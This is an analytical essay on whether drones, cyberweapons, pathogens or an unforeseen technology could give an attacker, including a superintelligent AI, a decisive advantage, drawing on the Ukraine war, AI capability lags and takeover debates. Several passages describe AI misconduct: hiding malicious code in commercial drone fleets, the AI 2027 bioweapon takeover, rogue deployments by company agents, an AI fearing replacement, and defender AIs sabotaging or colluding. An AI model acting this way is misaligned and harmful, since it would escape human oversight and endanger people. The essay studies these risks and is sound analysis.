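Calcara and colleagues reject the claims that drones favour attackers, that they help weak armies catch up with strong ones, and that they make close combat unnecessary. Their case studies cover drones that weigh more than 600 kilograms and can fly for many hours at medium altitude. They argue that modern air defences and jammers can stop these drones, and that using them well takes skilled crews and expensive support.

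Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, thinks the character of war has already changed. In CFR's *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, he calls the present an era of "precise mass". Armies used to choose between many crude weapons and a few accurate ones, but AI and cheap commercial technology now let even fairly weak forces have many accurate ones. War on the Rocks gives the example of the Houthis in Yemen, who have used Iranian technology to attack ships, costing shipping companies and the US Navy billions of dollars.

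The war in Ukraine has largely supported the sceptics on big drones. Lawfare quotes a Ukrainian pilot who gave the Gray Eagle, a large American drone, a 90 percent chance of being shot down by Russian air defences. Close combat also continues, with Russian soldiers infiltrating Ukrainian positions in groups of two to five. But the view that drones mainly help the stronger side fits small drones poorly, because FPV drones costing $300 to $400 have partly made up for Ukraine's shortages of shells and soldiers.

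Horowitz was right that numbers matter, but precise mass has not settled the war. He and his co-authors credit drones with much of Ukraine's success in retaking 78 square miles in five days in February 2026, but they describe Ukraine's gains as small and doubt that its better drones will make a settlement more likely. *How Ukraine won the first great robot war* (Tucker, 2026) had a premature headline in July, as the fighting continued into December. CNAS (2024) had already explained that neither side gained a decisive edge because each quickly copied the other's innovations, many of which used commercial parts.

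*The drone revolution?* argues that this debate divides people too sharply into believers and sceptics. The criticism is fair, because a weapon can transform how armies fight without determining which army wins.

### The price of an interception

Kasapoğlu estimates that a Shahed costs $20,000 to $30,000, while Just Security gives a figure of up to $50,000. A missile for the American Patriot air-defence system costs more than $3 million, enough for Russia to build about 100 Shaheds at $30,000 each. Patriot missiles are also scarce. Lockheed Martin made about 600 of the most advanced type in 2025, and Ukraine used about 700 in four winter months. Zoria (2026), in *Ukraine's sky has two kinds of threats now*, identifies ballistic missiles as the main gap in Ukraine's defences, and each Patriot missile fired at a drone leaves one fewer to use against them. Gulf states faced the same problem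 in March 2026, when hundreds of Iranian Shaheds rapidly depleted their stocks.

Ukraine counters Shahed drones with small interceptor drones that cost about $2,500 each. If half of them hit, stopping a $30,000 Shahed costs $5,000 on average, a sixth of its price. If only one in ten hit, the cost would be $25,000, still less than the Shahed. Radars and crews add to these costs. By early 2026 Ukrainian companies could make up to 1,000 interceptors a day. Owl Insight (2026), in *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*, counts 6,421 Russian drones in November, or about 214 a day, so Ukraine could make nearly five interceptors for each Russian drone.

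However, a $2,500 interceptor costs about six times as much as a $400 FPV drone, so soldiers rely heavily on nets, guns and jammers. A swarm of very small drones could exploit this cost difference unless defenders had a weapon that stopped many at once. In a 2025 demonstration, the American company Epirus disabled 49 drones with one pulse of microwaves. The Pentagon has now chosen four directed-energy weapons to field and test at American bases (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases*).

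### What doubling the attack does

If defenders stop 90 percent of drones, 100 out of every 1,000 get through. Doubling the attack doubles that number, unless the defenders run out of interceptors, crews or time. The table compares a defence without these limits to one that can stop at most 900 drones a night.

| Drones launched | Get through with no limit | Get through if defenders can stop only 900 |
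|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 1,100 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 3,100 |

In the limited case, the first doubling does little extra damage, but the second is disastrous. Defenders who have coped with every attack so far may therefore be much closer to failure than they appear. An attacker with a secret stockpile could exploit this by making its first attack its largest.

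Better drones can have the same effect as more drones. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that in late November Ukraine stopped 91 percent of Russia's slower drones but only 77 percent of its new jet-powered ones. At those rates, replacing the slower drones with jet-powered ones would let about two and a half times as many through, without Russia launching any more. The interception rates come from the Ukrainian military, and some drones that escape interception still miss their targets.

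### Range, weather and factories

Small drones usually run on batteries, which store less than a tenth as much useful energy per kilogram as petrol, even allowing for the heat that engines waste. Most small battery-powered drones therefore fly for less than an hour and fight within a few tens of kilometres of their launch sites. A Shahed burns fuel and can fly more than 1,000 kilometres, but its warhead usually weighs less than 100 kilograms, a tenth as much as a V-2's. An attacker using small drones against a country across an ocean must first bring them close to their targets by ship, aircraft or truck.

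Drones are also less useful when they cannot see. Horowitz and colleagues note that Ukrainian troops increasingly advance and resupply at night, in bad weather or under trees. Wind and ice can ground small drones. A worldwide attack would have to succeed in every kind of weather, or wait for good weather in many places at once.

Large drone factories are hard to hide. Satellite images, for example, suggest that Russia is expanding its Shahed production. Small workshops are easier to hide. More than 500 companies make drones in Ukraine, and years of Russian strikes have not significantly reduced their output.

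Just Security reports that almost 89 percent of Ukrainian drone producers depend on Chinese components, while Horowitz and colleagues say that the share of drones relying on them had fallen to about 38 percent by 2025. The two figures may be compatible, since a company can make some drones with Chinese parts and others without. An attacker that wanted to dominate the whole world would have to stockpile foreign parts or make its own, because its suppliers would be among its victims.

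### Holding territory and reaching submarines

Drones can make an area too dangerous to enter, but that does not give their owner control of it. Russian drone pilots have hunted civilians in Kherson, which Ukraine retook in 2022, but the attacks have not given Russia control of the city. Running a city also means giving orders, settling disputes and keeping the water on.

Ground robots may eventually do more of this. Kasapoğlu reports that in April 2026 Ukrainian forces took a Russian position using only drones and uncrewed ground vehicles. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, describes a front line that machines increasingly hold. But a trench is much easier to hold than a country, and an army repaired and recharged these machines. A government that already had police and officials could use drones to rule with far fewer soldiers.

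Submarines are harder for drone swarms to attack. Ukrainian sea drones have helped destroy or damage about 30 percent of the forces around Russia's Black Sea Fleet, but Russian submarines can still operate there. Aerial drones cannot follow a submarine underwater, and an underwater swarm would struggle to communicate because radio signals fade quickly in water.

Hively (2026), in *A Chinese team made a big splash*, reports a world-record underwater swarm of 116 drones. If each drone could detect a submarine one kilometre away, covering all the world's oceans at once would take about 115 million of them, roughly a million times the record. An attacker that could narrow the search to 1 percent of the ocean would still need more than a million, and the drones would have to find and sink the submarines before any could fire.

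### A secret stockpile

The strongest case for drones as a decisive weapon involves an AI that runs much of industry, perhaps with robots that build more robots. Such an AI could make drones in many ordinary factories, with few human workers who could reveal the plan. A hundred million drones weighing two kilograms each would weigh 200,000 tons, less than the cars the world makes in a day. The drones would not need scarce chips; *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) notes that Ukraine already uses small AI models on modest hardware.

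Smuggling so many drones into position would take thousands of truckloads, and the discovery of one could expose the plan. An AI could avoid much of this risk by selling the drones openly and hiding only their malicious software. Companies might buy millions to deliver parcels or inspect crops, and would keep them charged and close to every city. An attack could then begin everywhere within minutes, before defenders could study it or make more interceptors.

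This is a serious possibility, but the AI would have to add explosives to the delivery drones or find another way to do enough harm, and explosives would be hard to explain to a parcel company. Inspectors might find the hidden software, and a country that bought drones from several independent makers would be less likely to lose control of every fleet at once. The attack could still kill many leaders and soldiers and cripple bases whose aircraft were parked in the open. It would not reach missiles under concrete or submarines at sea, and the wreckage would help investigators identify who had built the drones, though perhaps not who had given the order.

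## Defenders who also have AI

Defenders in the past had to work out for themselves how a new weapon functioned and how to stop it, but future defenders could use AI for much of this work. If their AI were nearly as good as the attacker's, they might find a way to stop the weapon soon after the first attack, or have one ready beforehand. Whether any weapon could be decisive therefore depends partly on how far the defenders' AI is behind the attacker's.

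The capability lag is how many months the defenders' best AI trails the leader's. Published estimates probably understate it, because they compare released models and the leader may be keeping a better one to itself. The adoption lag is the further delay before defenders start using the AI they have. Defenders can also lose access to a model they rely on but don't control.

### How far behind the defenders are

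Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so these models show roughly what AI is available to defenders whom the leading companies won't supply. *Open-weight models*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, finds that they trail closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, by four months in general ability and six to seven months in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, finds a similar lag in hacking, down from a range of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* finds, across 17 tests, that the gap is larger where the questions are private. This suggests that public tests somewhat overstate the ability of open models, perhaps because developers prepare their models for those tests.

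| Models that are behind | Lag | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, general ability | 4 months | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Open-weight, hacking | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| Open-weight, hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI, mid-2026 |
| Open-weight, public tests | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open-weight, private tests | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
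| Chinese, general ability | 7 months on average since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

A few months' lead in AI can make a large practical difference. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe British and American government tests of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from July 2026. It completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded six or seven times. In another test, which involved exploiting 41 flaws in browser software, the best closed models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. If a weapon depended on an ability like that, defenders a few months behind might not be able to reproduce the attack to study it.

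Defenders can lose access to AI models much faster than a lag can grow. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to get licences before supplying its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that the company couldn't quickly separate its foreign users from the others, so it withdrew the models worldwide. The models became available again on July 1, but a country that had built its cyber defences around them would have been without them for more than two weeks.

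These delays can add up. Suppose a company keeps its best model secret for four months before releasing it, an open-weight model takes another four months to match it, and a government ministry needs six months to start using the open-weight model. The ministry is then 14 months behind the company, although the published lag is only four months.

An older model can still help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The model did not keep the agents out, so this shows only that defenders can get some help from a model anyone can download.

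### What a six-month lead is worth

A lead of a given length becomes more valuable as progress speeds up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence that progress is speeding up. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

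At twice the old pace, a six-month lead contains a year of earlier progress. At four times the old pace, it would contain two years. But an attacker would not get two years' worth of every kind of work in those six months, because factories and experiments would speed up less than software and design. Imagine a weapon that would once have taken 26 months:

| Stage | Time at the old pace | Speed-up | New time |
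|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 12 months | 4 times | 3 months |
| Building and testing | 12 months | 1.5 times | 8 months |
| Putting in place and using | 2 months | None | 2 months |
| Total | 26 months | 2 times | 13 months |

An attacker with a six-month lead would finish seven months after the defenders had caught up. Making the AI even better at design would not solve this, because the other stages would still take ten months. To use the weapon before the defenders have comparable AI at work, the attacker needs

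lead > design time + building and testing time + time to use the weapon

The lead here includes secrecy and slow adoption as well as the capability lag. The ministry 14 months behind would be a month too late.

This condition is only a rough guide. Defenders who catch up in time still have to notice the threat, devise a defense and deploy it. AI would probably speed up devising the defense most, since deploying it may require factories, deliveries and training. Defenders might also stop the weapon with an older AI model, or with no AI at all, if a crude defense is good enough.

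The lead an attacker would need depends on the technology. A cyberweapon needs little physical construction, so a lead of a few months might be enough to build one, though the weapon would still have trouble disarming anyone. A pathogen would need laboratory work and then weeks or months to spread. Pimpale's submarine-finding system would take two to four years even with a large lead in AI, and a robot industry that doubled yearly would need about 13 years to reach ten billion robots. For the last two to work, the defenders would have to be years behind, unless AI sped up construction far more than in the example.

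### Can gradual progress produce a decisive lead?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who forecasts AI progress, argued in 2019 that someone could get far enough ahead even if AI advances gradually across many companies and countries, as some people expect. He started from Paul Christiano's prediction that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

Kokotajlo argued that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. His example was the Germany of 1939 suddenly appearing in 1910. If progress were 10 times faster, a three-year lead would be equivalent to those 30 years, and if it were 100 times faster, a lead of about four months would be enough. He thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a future.

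A project could get that far ahead even if it invented less than the rest of the world. In Kokotajlo's model, each project can use all published inventions and its own secret ones. Suppose the world publishes 100 inventions a year, while the leading project makes ten more in secret and the second project makes eight. After three years the leader has 330 inventions, the second project has 324 and everyone else has 300. Kokotajlo expected research to speed up much more than leaks and spying. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project but still tested its own bomb four years after the Americans.

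Christiano objected that hiding inventions is expensive. Companies sell their technology because the income pays for more research, so a project that sold nothing would fall behind in a fast-growing economy. Kokotajlo replied that investors and parent companies had funded unprofitable AI projects for years, and that a government could fund one with taxes. Another reader suggested a company could sell the use of its AI without revealing how it worked, which is roughly what the leading companies do now.

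Others attacked the historical comparison. The Germany of 1939 relied on imported materials, so its tanks might have run out of fuel in 1910. A weapons lead of at least 30 years had also not been enough for the United States in Afghanistan. The 30-year figure applies to large countries, but a project that spends a billion dollars a year accounts for roughly a hundred-thousandth of the world economy and would have to grow enormously before such a lead let it dominate anyone.

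Kokotajlo himself made the most damaging criticism. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that a key argument in the original essay was "importantly flawed" and recommended against including the essay in a collection of the year's best. The problem is that faster progress can also help followers catch up. If a project six months behind starts working four times as fast, it can reach the leader's present position in six weeks.

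How the lead changes depends largely on who gets the faster tools. If everybody can use them, the lead measured in months shrinks, while the gap in progress stays about the same. If each project speeds up only when its own AI is good enough, the follower repeats the leader's path six months later, and the gap in progress grows as the leader accelerates. Recent figures slightly support the second possibility. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag was three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, so it did not shrink while progress was speeding up. But AISI found that the gap in hacking narrowed over about the same period, and neither measurement covers secret models.

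### When both sides spend more

Defenders may not need to catch up completely. In a 2019 article, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examined how the offence-defence balance (how much an attacker must spend to win compared with what a defender must spend to stop it) changes as both sides invest more. According to the summary in Murphy and Stone's *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), Garfinkel and Dafoe found that in hacking, more spending by both sides helps the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

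The attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. At first, the two sides search so little that they rarely find the same ones, and further searching gives the attacker more ways in. But a fixed program has a limited number of flaws, so a defender who keeps searching can eventually find nearly all of them. Suppose a program has 100, and each side has the same independent chance of finding each one:

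| Chance of finding each flaw | Average number that only the attacker finds | Chance the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | Over 99% |
| 50% | 25 | Over 99% |
| 90% | 9 | Over 99% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a simple model of a ground invasion. A small defending army leaves gaps along the border that the attacker can exploit, while a large enough one can cover the whole border.

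This affects how much the capability lag matters. If the attacker's AI finds all 100 flaws in a program and the defender's older AI finds only 50, the attacker has 50 ways in. If the defender's AI finds 99, the attacker has one, and an even better attacking AI could not find more. This holds only if the program stays the same and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. But real software keeps changing, and a superintelligence might discover a kind of flaw that older models could not recognise.

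The balance between attackers and defenders could also differ outside software. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think AI often favours attackers in biology, where cures arrive slowly, and against power and water systems, which are slow to receive software updates.

Many defenders also don't use the tools they already have. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40 percent used two-factor authentication, and 19 percent had trained any staff in security within the past year. Such neglect often did no harm when there were too few skilled hackers to attack everyone, but AI could make much smaller targets worth attacking.

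Delay is also becoming more dangerous. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. The Next Web quotes a critic who says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

An attacker who wants to do as much harm as possible can target the organisations slowest to adopt AI defences, so unprepared hospitals and water companies make a catastrophe more likely. But disarming a country requires defeating the best-prepared defenders too, including the armed forces, so the time an average organisation takes to adopt AI defences is a poor guide to whether an attack would achieve that.

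### The takeover in AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its darker ending, American and Chinese AIs together design a successor called Consensus-1, supposedly to keep the peace between the two countries. Consensus-1 spreads factories and solar panels across much of the Earth. In mid-2030 it releases about a dozen slow-acting biological weapons, waits until they have infected almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors, including submarine crews.

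Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, disputes that victory would be this easy in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He argues that the scenario gives the leading AI almost unlimited powers while everyone else's defences stay much the same, even though scientists in the scenario can cure cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, he reasons, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

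He thinks several biological defences together could reduce the spread of airborne diseases tenfold or twentyfold, and that constant genetic sequencing would probably reveal a silent infection. He expects defenders to win eventually in cybersecurity as well, because developers with good AI could find the flaws in their code before releasing it. People could defend themselves against an extremely persuasive AI by having a slightly weaker one check its claims.

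Buterin's standard for these defences is that an AI attack should have a high chance of at least partly failing, but he does not expect them to make it harmless. His biological argument excludes mirror life and mosquito-sized killer drones, although he doubts that either would give the AI a sudden, clean victory. He suggests that the risk of failure might deter an AI that already has a great deal to lose. That seems reasonable for an AI with a comfortable position, but less so for one that expects its developers to replace it.

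Buterin's defences also depend on three conditions. Consensus-1 must not control all the local authorities responsible for security, it must not be able to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not persuade people that defending themselves is unnecessary. The first condition fails in the scenario, since governments have already handed much of their power to the AI. Kokotajlo added in his reply to Buterin that nobody in this ending ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so people have no AI of their own that they can trust to defend them.

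This answer keeps the scenario plausible but makes it a weaker example of a decisive technology. By the time Consensus-1 uses its biological weapons, it has factories, robots and political influence, and no serious rival. The weapons finish a takeover that it has mostly achieved by other means. Buterin's argument is stronger against an AI that tries to win much earlier with a pathogen alone.

### How rivals can shorten a lead

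Theft is the quickest way to catch up, because a stolen model can be as good as the original from the first day. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that security experts at major AI companies think "we're probably penetrated by the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] already". A thief would still need enough chips to run the model, and the stolen copy would stop improving unless the thief could continue the research or steal the next version.

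Followers can also train their models on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese developers can do with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States, such as through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. They think distillation deserves particular attention because it may matter a lot and be relatively easy to stop. They want to know how large the gap between American and Chinese models would be if American companies slowed down.

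The same distinction matters if the leader becomes more secretive. Rivals cannot distil a model they cannot use, so a company that stopped releasing its models would cut them off from one source of progress. They might then lag behind its hidden models by much more than the four to seven months in public comparisons. But the company would lose the income from selling those models, and its employees could still leak or sell its secrets.

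Governments can lengthen a lead by restricting chips. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Increasing the lead from seven months to nine would not give an attacker enough time for the 13-month weapon, but a nine-month lead could be enough if the Chinese government then took another five months to adopt the new models.

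Rivals that can't keep up may try to slow the leader down. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state racing alone towards superintelligence should expect sabotage, because its rivals would fear both that it would succeed and that it would lose control of the AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction. A rival might begin by spying, then use hackers or insiders to secretly spoil a model's training. If that failed, it could openly attack the computers or their power supply, bomb the data centres, or threaten other targets.

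The leader would find it hard to prevent all of this. Large data centres are visible from space, and Hendrycks and colleagues say current defences can't protect them from hypersonic missiles. They estimate that building them underground could take three to five times as long. Training also goes wrong without any interference, so the leader might mistake careful sabotage for an ordinary failure.

Sabotage may be less dependable than this suggests. A rival has to recognise the dangerous project in time, which is difficult if progress is fast and much of it is secret. A single successful attack might delay the leader by only two months, reducing a six-month lead to four, so the rival would have to keep attacking, as the Allies did at Leuna. Destroying a finished model with copies in several places would be harder still. Bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start the war the attack was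 meant to prevent. The leader can also sabotage its rivals, and if it has better AI hackers, it might gain more time than it loses.

### Defenders who cannot trust their own AI

The defenders' AI might not be on their side, though the discussion of lags assumes it would be. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge. That is far from a takeover, but many defenders would get their AI from these companies.

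An untrustworthy AI could leave one flaw unrepaired or recommend a vaccine that doesn't work well. It might also cooperate with the attacking AI, as happens in *AI 2027*. Even a trustworthy AI would be less useful if its owners felt they had to check everything it did. If it designed a countermeasure in two days and people took six weeks to decide whether to trust it, the defenders would lose most of the benefit of its speed.

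Some kinds of work are easier to check than others. Engineers can test a patch, and a computer can verify a mathematical proof that a program has certain properties, whoever wrote the proof. A military plan is much harder to test, because defenders may not learn whether it works until they are attacked. Defenders might therefore be able to use a suspect AI for much of their cyber defence while keeping it away from decisions about retaliation.

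Defenders could also ask several AIs to review the same work. As with the parts of an arsenal or a power grid, this helps much less if the AIs share a weakness, such as the same hidden goal. Models from different developers are less likely to share such a goal, but developers who train on the outputs of the leader's models, a practice called distillation, may copy some of their faults along with their abilities. Distillation could help defenders catch up while making their AIs less useful as checks on one another.

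## The argument that the decisive technology cannot be foreseen

Engineered pathogens, self-replicating machines, cyberweapons and drone swarms all have weaknesses that would make it hard to win with one of them alone. Some people think this proves very little, because a superintelligence would probably use something else. For example, Zvi's *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* ends a list of possible superweapons with "things we aren't even imagining".

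The best-known version of this argument is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In numbered steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. A superintelligence would be far better than people at science, invention and strategy.
2. The laws of physics allow technologies much more powerful than any that people have built, including some that nobody has imagined.
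3. At least one of these technologies would let its inventor defeat everyone else.
4. A superintelligence in conflict with humanity could find and build such a technology before anyone stopped it.
5. People cannot say beforehand what the technology would be, because they would need the superintelligence's abilities to work it out.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that humanity would lose, and that nobody should be reassured because they cannot name the winning weapon. They call the details of the future "hard calls" and the overall result an "easy call", according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reports that they compare the conflict to a cavalry regiment from 1825 fighting a modern army.

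Most people who accept that superintelligence is possible would agree that it would be a better inventor than humans are. They disagree about whether any technology would be decisive on its own, and whether an AI could build it in time. Yudkowsky and Soares answer yes to both questions and support their answers largely with analogies.

### Losing to a stronger chess player

Anyone can predict that Stockfish, a leading chess program, will beat them, even though hardly anyone can predict its moves. Yudkowsky made the same point in a 2008 essay about Garry Kasparov, the former world champion. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can predict a defeat without describing how it would happen.

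However, the prediction about Stockfish relies on the results of a huge number of games. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal estimates his chance of beating it at 1 in 1.3 million. Under the standard rating formula, this corresponds to a gap of about 2,450 points, and players get their ratings by playing one another. No superintelligence has ever fought humanity, so nobody can calculate a similar figure for that contest.

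Chess also has fixed rules and gives both sides equal armies. Even then, greater skill does not win every game of this kind. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can draw against any opponent, however intelligent. Chess leaves much more room for skill, but matches in which the program started at a disadvantage show that skill can make up for only so much:

| Year | Program | Human opponent | Human's advantage | Result |
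|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Rybka | Jaan Ehlvest, grandmaster | A pawn | Program won 5.5–2.5 |
| 2008 | Rybka | John Meyer, master | A knight | Human won 4–0 |
| 2016 | Komodo | Hikaru Nakamura, grandmaster | A pawn, a rook for a knight, or free moves | Program won 2.5–1.5 |
| 2020 | Komodo | David Smerdon, grandmaster | A knight | Human won 5–1 |

Chess programs that were practically unbeatable on equal terms lost badly when they started without a knight. By the usual count, a knight is worth three pawns and a whole army, apart from the king, is worth 39, so the programs were missing less than 8 percent of their army. An AI that started with no weapons, money or land would be at a far greater disadvantage against the rest of the world.

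But those programs had not learned to play from such positions. The developers of another program, Leela, later trained versions for handicap games, and these have beaten many grandmasters in fast games while starting without a knight. Anyone who concluded in 2020 that a knight was too large a handicap for any program would have been proved wrong within about five years. An AI could also gain resources in ways that chess doesn't allow. AI Frontiers mentions a language model with a social media account that came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency after asking its audience for money.

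An AI would not have to play perfectly to win. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* points out that Stockfish has blind spots and still dominates. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* argues that an AI would only have to make decisions slightly more consistently than its opponents. If a conflict consisted of 101 separate contests and the AI had a 55 percent chance of winning each one, it would win most of them about 84 percent of the time. If its opponents started 20 contests ahead, its chance of finishing in front would fall to about 16 percent. Raising its chance in each contest to 65 percent would increase its chance of finishing in front to about 86 percent, even with that handicap. The outcome therefore depends on how large the AI's advantage is compared with its handicap, which chess results cannot establish.

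### What defeated the Aztecs and the Incas

Yudkowsky and Soares also compare humanity to the Aztecs, who had never seen horses, steel swords or guns and so could not have listed what the Spanish would bring in 1519. The analogy is much weaker if something other than those weapons defeated the Aztecs.

Kokotajlo (2020) examined three conquests that began with surprisingly small forces. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztecs, Francisco Pizarro conquered the Incas, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo thinks the invaders had better, but not overwhelmingly better, technology and more experience of conquest and diplomacy. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have taken Mexico.

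Cortés relied heavily on local allies. For the final assault on Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, he had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers, 16 cannons and between 80,000 and 200,000 allies, who made up about 99 percent of his force. A year earlier, the Aztecs had driven him out of the city and killed several hundred of his men, even though the Spaniards had horses, steel and guns. Smallpox then reached the city and killed many people, including the new emperor, before Cortés returned.

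Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured the Inca ruler that November. An epidemic and a civil war had already weakened the empire. Even so, an independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572.

Some critics think Kokotajlo gave disease too little weight. He replied that it could not have reduced the empires' strength by more than about 90 percent, so a small force had still conquered societies perhaps 1,000 times its size, instead of 10,000. One critic answered that a society that has lost 90 percent of its people may hardly function. But losses on that scale took several generations, and the first epidemic in Mexico killed a much smaller share. Disease also did little to help Albuquerque, whose opponents had lived with the same diseases as the Portuguese. He had an advantage in ships and cannon, but he captured ports rather than large inland empires,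 and he failed to take Aden in 1513.

Other critics say the gap in weapons was larger than Kokotajlo allowed, especially because the Aztecs and Incas had no experience of fighting cavalry. He also dismissed luck too quickly, because he thought the conquistadors had few failures. Of the roughly 300 men who marched into Florida under Pánfilo de Narváez in 1528, only four are known to have survived. Kokotajlo later read several histories of the conquests and says in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that his overall opinion has not changed.

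Kokotajlo's main conclusion, that a small force can sometimes take over a much larger society, still seems right. But it supports a takeover that uses allies and exploits divisions, which he thinks an AI could achieve without godlike technology. It gives little support to the idea of a single weapon that wins on its own. The Aztecs could have foreseen one of the main causes of their defeat, because Cortés's most important allies, the Tlaxcalans, were their old enemies. Smallpox was unforeseeable, but the Spanish had not invented it and did not control its spread.

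### Fearon's "Calvinball"

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon uses the name "Calvinball" for debates in which an AI may have any power that physics allows. The name comes from a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along.

No defence ever counts as good enough, because somebody can always imagine one more capability that would defeat it. Fearon suggests that a country could disconnect its nuclear command system and smuggle bombs past any missile defence. He responds to the idea that an AI might detect every smuggler with "That would really be something." Somebody can also imagine an AI that brainwashes or blackmails the people who run the command system, and Fearon admits that he doesn't know what anyone could do about that.

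He argues that if the possible threats are unlimited, the only rational policy is to destroy all such research immediately, everywhere, and by force if necessary. Racing to build the AI first would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such powers.

Fearon's objection is a serious problem for anyone who uses an unnamed wonder weapon to justify a race, but less so for Yudkowsky and Soares, who accept something close to his conclusion. Kraus reports that they want an international treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down research that could lead to superintelligence. That policy would be extreme, but the danger is no less real for it. The objection works better against using the argument to choose between defences, because a government that assumes its enemy can overcome any defence has no reason to prefer air filters to submarines.

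### What even a superintelligence could not do

Fearon thinks it is more useful to ask what a superintelligence could not do. He cites a 2025 RAND working paper by Edward Geist and Alvin Moon, *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, which proposes a framework for finding such limits in physics and in the theory of computation. As some problems get larger, the number of possible solutions grows so quickly that no computer could try them all. For example, there are more ways to order visits to 60 places than atoms in the observable universe.

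As with Geist's argument about disarming strikes, such limits may not rule out an answer that is good enough. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists several limits on superintelligence, including the speed of light and the energy computation requires, but notes that those from complexity theory often describe the worst case. In 2006, for example, researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points and proved it was the shortest without checking every route. *10 quick takes about AGI* adds that results in complexity theory are mainly about fully general methods. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, argues that even a small advantage in intelligence can bring disproportionately large rewards.

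Chaos also limits prediction, because tiny differences in a chaotic system grow until they change the outcome. Suppose a bouncing ball's position is uncertain by the width of an atom, about a ten-billionth of a metre. If the uncertainty grows tenfold at each bounce, it reaches ten centimetres after nine bounces. *The Power of Intelligence* argues that, because of quantum physics, no observer, however intelligent, can remove all of this uncertainty. One reader of *superintelligence is not omniscience* replied that a superintelligence would choose plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. A good pinball player, for instance, catches the ball on a flipper instead of calculating its next 20 bounces.

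That reply works when the AI can keep observing and correcting, but less well for an attack that has to succeed everywhere at once, such as a disarming nuclear strike, which may leave no time for corrections.

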